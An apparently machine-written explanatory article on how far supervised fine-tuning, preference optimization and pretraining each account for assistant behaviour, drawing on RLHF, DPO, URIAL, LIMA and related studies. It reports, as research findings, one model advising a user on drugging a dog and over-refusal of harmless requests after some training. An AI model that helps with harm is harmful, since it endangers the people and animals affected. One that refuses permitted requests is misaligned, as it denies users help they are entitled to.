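# How much of assistant behaviour comes from instruction data and how much from preference optimization

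## The training stages and what it means to credit one of them

A large language model is a neural network that takes text as input and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Developers turn one into an assistant in stages. In pretraining, the first stage and the one that uses the most text, the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, papers and code. Many developers add midtraining, a shorter phase of the same training on selected data. The result is the base model, and all later training is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers to instructions. In preference optimization, it trains on judgements of which of two answers is better. Developers often then use reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and code, where a program can check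 the answer.

Someone who uses the finished assistant sees only the combined effect of the training stages. The model answers the question, usually well, and declines harmful requests. Anyone who wants to change one of those behaviours needs to know which stage produced it.

### From base model to assistant

A base model continues text. The RLHF Book, Nathan Lambert's online textbook on post-training, illustrates this with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, answered George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida and John McCain before producing stray lines like those on web pages, including one about plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI post-trained from the same base model, named Bush in a full sentence, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. Both models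 gave the right name, but the base model continued the prompt as the opening of a document, which could go on in many directions.

The classic method for getting from one to the other dates from InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from the base model GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors. The contractors wrote example answers for an SFT set of roughly 13,000 prompts and ranked model outputs for 33,000 prompts. A second network learned to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts then trained the SFT model to produce outputs that this network scored highly.

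Recent recipes have more stages, and the stages are less distinct. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Training began with up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion of midtraining, and another 50 or 100 billion to extend the length of text the models can handle. SFT, preference optimization and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards followed. The team deliberately included instruction data and worked reasoning in the midtraining mix, so the base model had trained on assistant-like text before post-training began. They also trained a variant by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, skipping SFT and preference optimization. SFT datasets have also grown. According to Lambert's *Lecture 2*, part of a course that accompanies the textbook, the SFT set for Tülu 3 held about 300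 million tokens, while the reasoning SFT set for Olmo 3, about a year later, held about 20 billion.

### What SFT optimises

Before SFT, developers wrap each example in a chat template, a set of special markers that show where the system instructions, the user's message and the assistant's answer begin and end. For an instruction x with a given answer y, the loss (the quantity that training makes as small as possible) is

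SFT loss = −log π(y | x)

averaged over the training set. Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole answer. Since the model produces an answer token by token, the loss is a sum over tokens. A token to which the model already gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.1, and one at probability 0.01 adds 4.6, so the largest part of the loss comes from tokens the model found unlikely. As Lambert explains, developers usually leave the system and user tokens out of the sum; the model learns how to respond and gets no training in how to ask. The marker that closes the answer normally stays in, which is how a model that used to run on learns to stop.

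This loss uses no examples of bad answers and has no term that keeps the model close to its starting point. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, shows that minimising it is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the source of the answers and the model being trained. Ideally, the trained model would therefore imitate that source, whatever model it started from. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, likewise note that SFT can converge to a distribution arbitrarily far from the base model. In practice, the starting model still has an influence because it determines how the training generalises to prompts outside the training set.

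### What preference optimization optimises

Preference optimization trains on comparisons. In Lambert's example, a judge sees two one-sentence explanations of why the sky is blue and picks the one that gives the scattering of short wavelengths as the cause over the one that refers vaguely to light and physics.

RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) first fits a reward model to many such choices. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the usual assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, is that

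P(judge prefers a to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The predicted chance that the judge picks an answer is 50% when the two scores are equal, 73% when that answer's score is higher by 1, and 99.3% when it is higher by 5. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change these predictions, because they depend only on the difference between scores. Training fits the scores by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

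The language model then trains to earn a high score without straying too far from where it began:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ ρ)

E averages over answers that the model itself samples. The reference model ρ is usually the SFT model, KL(π ‖ ρ) is the average of log(π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)) over those sampled answers, and β sets how heavily the objective penalizes departure from ρ. Ouyang and colleagues used a β of 0.02. One reason for the penalty is that the reward model is accurate only near the answers on which it trained. Another reason would hold even for a perfect reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that without the penalty, the best possible model puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring answer and loses all variety.

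The objective has an exact solution. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive it in a few lines. For one prompt, write the objective as a sum over all possible answers:

Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β log(π(y) / ρ(y)) ]

Because r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

−β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / [ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β)] )

The terms in the square brackets need not add up to one. Call their sum Z, and divide by it to get a proper probability distribution:

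q(y) = ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective is now β log Z − β KL(π ‖ q). Z does not depend on the model being trained, and the KL divergence is zero when π equals q and positive otherwise, so the best model is q. It gives each answer a probability equal to its reference probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Korbak and colleagues interpret this formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

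### When the starting model anchors the result

Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z and leaves a rule about odds:

new odds = reference odds × exp(reward advantage / β)

Suppose the SFT model almost always complies with a harmful request, and the odds of a refusal are one in a million. Suppose also that every refusal scores 5 points higher than every compliant answer, so the judge would prefer the refusal 99.3% of the time. At β = 1 the multiplier is exp(5), about 148, which raises the odds of a refusal to roughly one in 6,700, so refusals stay rare despite the judge's near-certain preference for them. At β = 0.1 the multiplier is exp(50), about 5 × 10²¹, and the model practically always refuses. The two kinds of answer are equally likely at a β of about 0.36. The KL penalty leads to the same result. Moving all the probability onto answers that had one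 chance in a million produces a KL divergence of 13.8, the natural logarithm of a million. The penalty is β times that divergence, so it exceeds the 5-point gain at β = 1, where it is 13.8, but not at β = 0.1, where it is 1.4.

In theory, a small β lets preference optimization overturn almost anything in the reference model. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), as β goes to zero, the probability concentrates on the highest-scoring answers among those the reference model supports. This rules out few answers, since a language model gives nearly every string some positive probability. Sampling is the tighter limit in practice, because reinforcement learning works on answers the model produces. If an answer has a one-in-a-million chance, 100,000 samples would contain no instance of it nine times out of ten. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of this kind of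 training, says that the method cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes. Fan also cautions that practical algorithms only approximate the optimum in the formula. Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on a model's own samples has an implicit bias towards whichever solution lies closest to the starting model. The reference model therefore constrains the result more than a small β suggests.

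SFT does not have this difficulty with the rare refusal, because a developer can write the refusal as the target answer and train the model on it. This difference is the theoretical argument for a common division of labour. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes SFT as establishing broad behaviour and preference optimization as re-ranking behaviours the model can already produce.

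Direct preference optimization (DPO) complicates that picture. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula for q around to express the reward through the model itself: r(y) = β log(π(y) / ρ(y)) + β log Z. In a comparison of two answers to the same prompt Z cancels, so a developer can train on the comparisons directly, with no separate reward model:

DPO loss = −log σ( β [ log(π(chosen) / ρ(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / ρ(rejected)) ] )

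Suppose β is 0.1 and training has so far raised the log-probability of the chosen answer by 2 relative to the reference model and lowered that of the rejected answer by 3. The margin is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, σ(0.5) is 0.62, and the loss is about 0.47, down from 0.69 when both log-ratios were zero. The odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one have already grown by a factor of 148, but most of the loss remains, so training will keep widening the gap between them.

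The two answers in a DPO pair need not come from the model in training. Rafailov and colleagues note that developers would like to reuse public comparison sets, and the model may seldom write answers like the chosen ones in those sets. Ettinger and colleagues report that their comparison data extended the model's reasoning beyond what SFT alone could provide, which is hard to reconcile with the view that preference optimization only re-ranks answers the model could already produce. However, DPO's loss depends on the difference between the two answers, so the comparison does little to directly reinforce or discourage a quality they share, such as the same political stance.

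In Fan's account, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards keeps the same objective and changes only the source of the reward, from a model of human preferences to a check of correctness. Developers who aim at reasoning or agent tasks often go straight from an instruction-tuned model to this stage, skipping preference optimization, according to *What Broke & Why*.

### The parts of assistant behaviour

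A training stage can change one part of assistant behaviour without changing another, so this section separates answering in the right format from the quality of help. Answering in the right format means treating the text as a request, replying in the assistant's role and stopping when the reply is complete. Quality of help is separate because a correctly formatted reply can still be useless. Ouyang and colleagues told their labellers that a helpful output answers the question the user meant to ask, asks for clarification when an instruction is too confusing, and does not ramble.

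Refusal means declining harmful requests, ideally without declining harmless ones that resemble them. It can conflict with helpfulness, and the training data then determine which takes priority. InstructGPT's labellers prioritized helpfulness over truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling the training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Ouyang and colleagues left the training of refusals to later work, so InstructGPT's preference stage is poor evidence of what preference optimization can do for refusal.

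Expressed values are the positions a model takes on contested questions. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) measures them by asking a model 50 questions on each of 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, and sampling five responses to each question. GPT-4o then estimates the probability that each response supports, opposes or stays neutral on the topic. The model's value on a topic is the average of each of these three probabilities across its responses. Two of the researchers checked 100 cases, and their agreement with GPT-4o was 92%. The method measures only what the model writes, not any beliefs behind it.

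Finally, character is the manner that persists across topics, such as warmth, bluntness, and the way the model describes itself. The RLHF Book contrasts two replies to a user panicking about a presentation the next day. Both recommend some practice and rest, but only one begins by acknowledging that the situation is stressful.

There are reasons to expect these parts to have different origins. Every SFT example demonstrates the format, so even a small dataset repeats it many times. The data contains refusals only if someone included harmful requests. Warmth may be easier to recognise when comparing responses than to write out as a rule. The RLHF Book traces RLHF to such problems, where people find it hard to specify what they want.

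### What it means to credit a stage

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, use a definition from causal statistics. The effect of a stage is the behaviour of the final model minus the behaviour it would have had without that stage's updates but with all the others. Only the final model exists, so finding the effect requires a second training run or an estimate of how the other model would behave.

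Crediting a training stage with a behaviour can mean three different things. A stage is sufficient for a behaviour if the base model shows it after that stage alone. A stage is necessary if a model trained with every other stage lacks the behaviour. The marginal contribution of a stage is the change in a measured score when developers add it to the stages already in place.

The credit a stage gets can depend heavily on whether the other stage is already in place. Suppose the base model scores 5 for helpfulness, 60 with SFT alone, 30 with preference optimization alone, and 70 with both. The two stages together add 65 points.

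| Order in which the stages are added | SFT adds | Preference optimization adds |
|---|---|---|
| SFT first | 55 | 10 |
| Preference optimization first | 40 | 25 |
| Average of the two orders | 47.5 | 17.5 |

Using the same four scores, preference optimization gets credit for 15% of the improvement if it comes second and 38% if it comes first. The shares differ because the stages overlap. Either one could have supplied 15 of the 65 points, and those points are credited to whichever comes first. Experiments that remove one stage from the full recipe credit them to neither stage. Removing SFT lowers the score by 40 points and removing preference optimization lowers it by 10, which accounts for only 50 of the 65. Zhang and colleagues avoid retraining by estimating the effect of each update separately and adding the estimates, but this sum cannot account for overlap between stages.

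The average in the bottom row is the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) lists the four conditions that only this rule satisfies. Applied to training stages, they require that the shares add up to the whole gain, a stage that never changes the score gets nothing, interchangeable stages get equal shares, and a stage's share of a summed score equals the sum of its shares of the separate scores. The rule is fair but has two drawbacks here. First, each added stage doubles the number of models to train, a problem that *Why did the distribution change?* (2021) notes for the method in general. Three post-training stages already require eight models. Second, the rule gives equal weight to an order that developers rarely use. SFT after preference optimization has no loss term to preserve what came before,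 so the final score might well differ from 70. Someone who cares only about the usual order can put all the weight on it, which returns the shares to 55 and 10.

Whether a stage counts as "necessary" or "sufficient" also depends on the threshold for helpfulness. If the threshold is a score of 50, SFT is both necessary and sufficient, and preference optimization is neither. At 65, both stages are necessary, so neither is sufficient alone. At 25, either stage is sufficient alone, so neither is necessary. Anyone who claims that a stage "creates" helpfulness therefore needs to specify the measure, the threshold and the other stages present.

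Crediting a stage also requires describing its data, because the stage's name covers both a method and whatever data the developers used. If the midtraining mix includes instruction data, the base model learns some assistant behaviour before SFT or preference optimization begins, so neither stage accounts for it. If an already post-trained model wrote the SFT answers, some of the behaviour credited to SFT comes from that model's preference training.

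The evidence bears on three views of where assistant behaviour comes from. The first is that it comes mostly from pretraining, and post-training brings out what the base model already contains. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described fine-tuning as unlocking abilities GPT-3 already had, with less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. The superficial alignment hypothesis is a later and stronger version of this view. The second view is that behaviour comes mostly from SFT, with instruction data establishing it and preference optimization seldom changing it. Bhatia and colleagues found this for expressed values, except where the two answers in each comparison clearly differed in the values they expressed. The third view is that preference optimization contributes substantially, because comparisons produce qualities that imitation does not. The RLHF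 Book says that developers who want the best performance cannot easily do without preference optimization.

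## Assistants made with a prompt or a small training set

If pretraining supplies most of assistant behaviour, a little extra text or training should be enough to bring it out. Between 2021 and 2024, researchers tested this by putting sample conversations in a base model's prompt, by running SFT on about 1,000 examples, and by training on data not designed to teach instruction following. Their results provided most of the early evidence for the pretraining view. None of these assistants went through preference optimization, so the experiments mainly compare the effects of pretraining with those of post-training as a whole.

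### Conversations in the prompt

The first of these assistants, described in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), came about a year before ChatGPT. Askell and colleagues at Anthropic, which later built Claude, made it by placing 14 fictional conversations between a person and an AI assistant before the user's question. Two of the researchers wrote the conversations, about 4,600 words in all, without a systematic procedure. For a base model, the natural continuation of 14 such conversations is another one with the same assistant.

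They tried this on models of up to 52 billion parameters. On tests of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, larger models scored higher even without the prompt, and the gain from the prompt also grew with size. None of the 14 conversations in the prompt contained a refusal, yet the larger prompted models still did better on the harmlessness tests, so the prompt affected responses to requests that its examples did not cover. The prompt made small models worse at programming and the largest slightly better.

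A prompt of that length takes up room in every conversation. Askell and colleagues removed it through context distillation, which trains a model without the prompt to make the predictions that the original model makes with it:

distillation loss = KL( p(· | prompt, x) ‖ π(· | x) )

Here p is the original base model, which stays fixed, and π is the copy being trained. The loss is zero when the copy behaves without the prompt exactly as the original does with it. This is effectively SFT with the prompted base model as the teacher, and the only new human contribution is the 14 conversations. Because the base model already shows the target behaviour when prompted, a change in the weights is by itself poor evidence that training has added an ability.

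### Base and post-trained models compared token by token

Another approach is to measure how likely the base model was to write a finished assistant's answers. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, collected answers to 1,000 instructions from Llama-2-7B-chat, which Meta trained with SFT and RLHF. The chat model always chose its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model, Llama-2-7B, the instruction and the answer so far, and checked where it ranked the chat model's next token. They called the position unshifted if the token ranked first, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower.

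On average, 77.7% of positions were unshifted and 92.2% were unshifted or marginal, which leaves 7.8% shifted. Across three pairs of 7B models, Lin and colleagues put the shifted share at 5% to 7%. In an answer about dog breeds, the word "Chihuahua" and the breed's weight and length fell at unshifted positions. The shifted tokens were mostly openings such as "Hello" and "Thank", connecting words such as "However", and the beginnings of apologies and refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot". The differences shrank as an answer went on. After about five tokens, the chat model's choice ranked, on average, better than fifth in the base model's list.

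Lin and colleagues took this as direct support for the superficial alignment hypothesis. However, the method makes the base model look closer to the chat model than it is, because at every position the base model is continuing an answer that the chat model began. In an answer of 200 tokens, the two models' first choices would differ at about 45 positions, and at about 16 of them the chat model's token would fall outside the base model's top three. Without the chat model's text to continue, the base model would be writing a different answer after the first few of these. A single token can also matter a great deal, as when an answer to a harmful request opens with "Sorry" or "Sure". Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, compare the situation to chess, where a weak engine may agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but knowing which of the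 other 5% to change, and how, could be very complicated.

The token ranking also does little to separate the effects of the two post-training stages. The post-trained model was Llama-2-7B-chat in one of the three pairs and an SFT-only model, Vicuna-7B or Mistral-7B-Instruct, in the other two. The share of shifted tokens and the tokens themselves were similar in all three pairs. This is less surprising for Vicuna, because its SFT data came from users' conversations with ChatGPT and probably passed on some of the effect of ChatGPT's preference training.

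### Three examples in a prompt

If the difference lies mainly in a few stylistic tokens, a prompt that demonstrates the style might be enough to supply them. Lin and colleagues wrote such a prompt, called URIAL. It begins with general instructions, adapted from those for Llama-2-chat, that describe a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Three sample questions with answers follow, on renewable energy, how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and how to torture a friend who stole money. The researchers wrote the answers in the style of ChatGPT, with a friendly opening, a numbered list where one fits, and a short summary. In the answer to the torture question, the assistant comforts the user, explains the ethical problem and suggests other steps. The prompt is 1,011 tokens long and is the same for every request.

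GPT-4 then scored answers to 800 ordinary instructions on five qualities, each from 1 to 5, and ChatGPT scored the safety of answers to 200 harmful instructions. Some of the results follow.

| Model | Helpfulness | Safety | Average of all six scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, bare template | 3.05 | 1.57 | 2.90 |
| Llama-2-7B, plain examples | 3.32 | 1.97 | 3.18 |
| Llama-2-7B, URIAL | 4.22 | 4.29 | 4.33 |
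| Llama-2-7B-chat | 4.10 | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B, URIAL | 4.57 | 4.92 | 4.63 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 4.36 | 4.75 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B, URIAL | 4.72 | 4.96 | 4.74 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 4.50 | 5.00 | 4.67 |

With the URIAL prompt, the two stronger base models scored higher than their official post-trained versions. Replacing plain examples with URIAL raised the average score by 1.15 points, although both prompts contain only a few examples and the weights are the same. The factuality score rose from 3.56 to 4.16, even though URIAL contains almost no facts relevant to the test questions. The answers more than doubled in length, so they may have included more of what the model knew. GPT-4 may also have given credit for style. Lin and colleagues cautioned that developers may still need to train models for coding, mathematics and work as agents.

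A prompted base model might score well while answering quite differently from the post-trained one. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, therefore tried to make base models reproduce particular answers. They used Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, and two sets of English questions that have more than one good answer. They measured similarity as the number of word stems two answers share, divided by the number that appear in either. Two Llama-2-chat answers to the same question overlapped by 0.34 on one question set and 0.36 on the other. With the best prompt, the closest of five base-model answers overlapped with a chat answer by 0.33 and 0.31.

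That prompt contained example answers from the chat model and a GPT-4 summary of the answer the base model was supposed to reproduce. The result shows that the base model can write such an answer from an outline, but not that it would choose the same content without one. On the question set about controversial topics, Llama-2-7B with no examples mostly argued for "yes" or "no" in about 37 words, whereas Llama-2-chat usually presented both sides in about 412. With URIAL, the base model wrote about 203 words, and GPT-4 gave it 3.18 for depth, against 4.48 for the chat model and 1.49 for the base model alone. Lake and colleagues found that the points missing from chat answers were mostly unhelpful, and that one chat answer tended to combine useful material scattered over several base-model answers. Post-training contributes by selecting and combining this material, even if all of it comes from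 pretraining.

### LIMA and its thousand examples

The best-known experiment of this period used SFT. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns its knowledge and abilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a small set of good examples should be enough. The researchers collected 1,000, totalling about 750,000 tokens. They took 400 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from an academic collection of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves in a uniform, helpful tone. Thirteen of the prompts they wrote were toxic or malicious, and the answers to these refused all or part of the request.

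LIMA trained LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on this set for 15 passes. The model's loss on held-out Stack Exchange answers got worse while its own answers got better, so the researchers chose the final checkpoint by hand, using 50 further prompts. The training used no reward model and no comparisons, but human preferences still influenced the result. The Stack Exchange answers in the set were the ones readers had voted highest, and the researchers filtered them for style and picked the checkpoint for the quality of its answers.

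Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with those of five other models on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of cases against GPT-4, 46% against Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA did better still against a version of LLaMA 65B trained on the 52,000 examples of the Alpaca dataset. The workers preferred GPT-4's answer to LIMA's in 57% of cases and Claude's in 54%. When GPT-4 judged the answers instead, it preferred LIMA's to its own in 19% of cases.

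Only the comparison between LIMA and Alpaca uses the same base model, and its result supports choosing training data carefully over collecting more of it. DaVinci003 differs from LIMA in its base model, its SFT data and its use of RLHF, so LIMA's lead over DaVinci003 cannot show that RLHF contributed nothing. To measure that contribution, Zhou and colleagues would have needed to compare LIMA with a version that also had preference optimization.

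"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" also graded the model's answers to 50 prompts on an absolute scale. Half were excellent, and six failed to meet the request. All 1,000 training examples consisted of one question and one answer, and in six of ten live conversations LIMA lost track of the request within three exchanges. Adding 30 sample dialogues to the training set raised the share of excellent replies from 45.2% to 76.1% and cut failures from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. Similarly, after training on six examples of answers with a prescribed structure, the model could write a marketing plan with the required headings, although none of the examples was a marketing plan. Learning from so few examples suggests that the model already had these abilities, but the training set still had to include a few examples of each kind of behaviour.

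Safety was LIMA's weakest area. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. It refused to give out a celebrity's address but advised a user on drugging a neighbour's dog. The thirteen refusals in its training data were enough to teach it to refuse when the harm was explicit, but not to do so reliably when the harm was implied.

In further experiments, Zhou and colleagues trained 7B models and had ChatGPT score their helpfulness from 1 to 6. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the score by half a point. Enlarging the filtered set from 2,000 examples to as many as 32,000 did not measurably raise it further.

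### Training on answers alone, or on a single task

Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on LIMA's answers without the instructions, a method they called response tuning. An automated judge compared the resulting model with the same base model after ordinary SFT on LIMA, and preferred the response-tuned model's answers 43.3% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality. The base model with no fine-tuning won 2.4% of its comparisons.

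Their explanation is that the base model already associates instructions with suitable answers but gives all such answers a very low probability. To test this, they took pairs of instructions and checked whether the model gave the right answer to an instruction a higher probability than the answer to the other one. Llama-2-7B did so in 80.4% of cases before SFT and 77.4% after. Training on answers makes assistant-like text more probable in general, and the association from pretraining then favours the relevant answer.

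*Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024) found the same with four newer base models and three datasets, this time with human judges. For Llama-3.1-8B, the judges rejected 94% of answers from the base model, 13% after training on LIMA's answers alone and 7% after ordinary SFT on LIMA. The instructions mattered more for detailed requests. On a test that breaks each request into separate requirements, Llama-3.1-8B met 36% of the requirements before training, 69% after training on Alpaca's answers alone and 77% after training on the full pairs. One model trained on answers alone was told to put keywords after each question and separate them with semicolons. It put them before the question and used commas.

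An and colleagues also added 500 refusals to the 1,000 LIMA answers, without showing the harmful requests that had prompted the refusals. Llama-3.1-8B trained on this mix refused 85% of unsafe requests, compared with 38% without the added refusals and 77% after ordinary SFT on full request-and-answer pairs. However, it also refused 29% of harmless requests that resembled unsafe ones, against 13% for the model trained on pairs. Mistral-7B, trained the same way, refused only 41% of unsafe requests, against 69% with pairs. The base models could evidently recognise many unsafe requests already, but training without the pairs made refusals less precise in Llama and less frequent in Mistral.

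Hewitt and colleagues then removed even the assistant-like answers from the training data. They trained each model on a single narrow task and tested it on general instructions. The table gives the share of comparisons each model won against the same base model trained on LIMA with ordinary SFT.

| Training data | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA answers without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
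| Arithmetic word problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

A model trained only on poems answered a question about the names of US states in prose. The model trained on arithmetic also answered in prose, but often added the four hash signs and the number that end every solution in its training data. Models trained on chess were the exception and replied to almost everything with a list of moves. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that this is partly because chess games begin in so few ways. They also warn developers that training a model for one task does not confine it to that task, so it needs the same safety testing as a general chatbot.

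Finally, they replaced training with three rules written by hand. The first steadily raises the probability of ending the answer as it gets longer. The second raises or lowers the probabilities of 15 particular tokens by fixed amounts, and the third penalises tokens that have already appeared. Each rule adds to a score s for every possible next token w, and the rules combine with the base model p as follows:

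new probability of w = p(w) × exp(s(w)) / Z

Z again makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the formula for the optimal model under a KL penalty, with β equal to 1 and a hand-written reward, but applied to one token at a time instead of a whole answer. A score of 4 multiplies a token's odds by about 55 relative to a token with a score of zero. With all three rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of comparisons, about as many as after training on arithmetic or poems. Without the rule about ending, it won 10.4%. A base model therefore seems to fall short of a minimally useful assistant in large part because it fails to stop, repeats itself and starts its answers badly.

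The quality was still low. Hewitt and colleagues printed three answers from the rule-based model and considered only one good. The model it sometimes beat was a 7B model trained on about 1,000 SFT examples, far below any commercial assistant even in 2024. These experiments show that pretraining already supplies the format of an answer and a modest level of helpfulness. They provide much less evidence that it supplies the quality users expect from a finished product.

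### Whether post-training adds little

The claim that post-training adds little is stronger than the claim that a little data suffices, and whether it holds depends on how demanding the test is. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested the stronger claim by running URIAL on a wider range of base models, including the base version of GPT-4, to which OpenAI gave them access. They used MT-Bench, a set of two-part conversations that GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10. Lin and colleagues had drawn only 8% of their test from MT-Bench.

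| Base model | First reply, URIAL | First reply, post-trained | Second reply, URIAL | Second reply, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 8.28 | 8.78 | 7.14 | 8.25 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

Llama 2 70B, one of the models in the original study, still scored slightly higher on the first reply with URIAL than with post-training. Newer models did clearly better with post-training. From Llama 2 70B to Llama 3 70B, the first-reply score rose by 0.1 for the prompted base model and by 1.6 for the post-trained one, so most of Meta's improvement between the two generations appeared on this test only after post-training. The Llama 2 result may therefore reflect the quality of post-training in 2023 as much as the power of pretraining.

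The score collapses on the second reply partly because the URIAL prompt contains no example with a follow-up question. When Zhao and colleagues extended its three examples to two exchanges each, the second-reply score of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 5.31 to 6.44. Adding three more such examples, with a line to separate the two groups, raised it to 6.71, a full point below the post-trained model. This gap did not show up in single-reply tests. Those tests also leave out long tasks in which a model has to use tools and recover from its own errors, which are now a large part of what assistants do.

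Adding more examples to the prompt did not close the gap either, as first-reply scores stopped improving after about 30 examples. Zhao and colleagues then searched for the three most useful additions to URIAL. These raised the first-reply score of Llama 3.1 8B from 6.95 to 7.81, within half a point of the official version. But they had selected the additions for their effect on MT-Bench. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo, the same prompt raised the win rate only from 7.3% to 8.2%.

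Prompting and SFT with the same examples gave Mistral-7B nearly identical first-reply scores up to about 50 examples. Beyond that, only SFT kept improving. The gap was larger on the second reply, where SFT on 4,000 single-exchange examples nearly matched the official model, while each addition to the prompt made the reply worse. Training apparently helped the model generalise from the examples in a way that prompting did not.

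The choice of judge and settings can affect the results more than the choice of method. When Zhao and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B no examples, GPT-4 scored its first replies at 6.25, not far below its 6.95 with URIAL. Human judges in the study by An and colleagues rejected 94% of the same base model's answers. The gap is probably partly because Zhao and colleagues used a repetition penalty, which is much like one of the three hand-written rules. An and colleagues also told their judges to reject any answer with repeated statements or unrelated content. A base model that answers the question and then rambles can therefore look nearly adequate on one test and fail another.

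The people who wrote these prompts and training sets also knew what they wanted an assistant to sound like. Askell and colleagues had no ChatGPT to copy, which makes their early result especially valuable. Later work often borrowed from finished assistants. Lin and colleagues imitated ChatGPT's lists, which they thought came from its reward model. Han, in *In-Context Alignment* (2023), went further and prompted base Llama-2 with examples similar to the user's question, chosen from a pool of 9,716 for which ChatGPT had written all the answers. The prompted model in such a study benefits from another company's preference optimization. The study shows that a base model can imitate a good assistant from a short description, but someone first had to find out which qualities people prefer.

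Developers have since used much larger SFT sets than LIMA's. Measured in tokens, using Lambert's figures, Tülu 3's set was about 400 times as large as LIMA's, and the set for Olmo 3's reasoning models was about 27,000 times as large. The comparisons above cover only models from 2024 and earlier, and they don't include assistants that were also trained using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

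### Assistant text in the pretraining data

A prompted base model is a fair test of pretraining only if its pretraining data contain no material from finished assistants. Ordinary web pages already include many questions with helpful answers, and An and colleagues suggest that base models learn to follow instructions from sources such as Stack Exchange. That would be an effect of pretraining on human text. But chatbot transcripts and instruction datasets bring some of the effects of post-training into the base model.

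The earliest results are the least exposed to this problem. Askell and colleagues published before ChatGPT was released, and the LLaMA model used in LIMA was trained on data from before then too. Llama-2 is a less certain case, so Hewitt and colleagues repeated their experiments on OLMo-7B, whose developers had not intentionally included instruction data in pretraining. The table above shows similar results for the two models. An and colleagues also confirmed their main finding on OLMo-7B. They argue that their other base models could not have seen much text in the chat format, because these models answered so badly before further training. This argument is weaker, since a model could learn a lot from transcripts in one format and still fail when the prompt uses another.

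Some evidence from inside newer models also points to human sources for the helpful character. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a direction in a model's internal activity that distinguishes its usual assistant character from other characters. The researchers extracted this direction from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, then added it to the activity of the base versions as they completed sentences about themselves. The base models tended to describe helpful kinds of people, and the association with being an AI came mainly from post-training. If the helpful character in these base models came mainly from chatbot transcripts, one would expect that association to appear before post-training.

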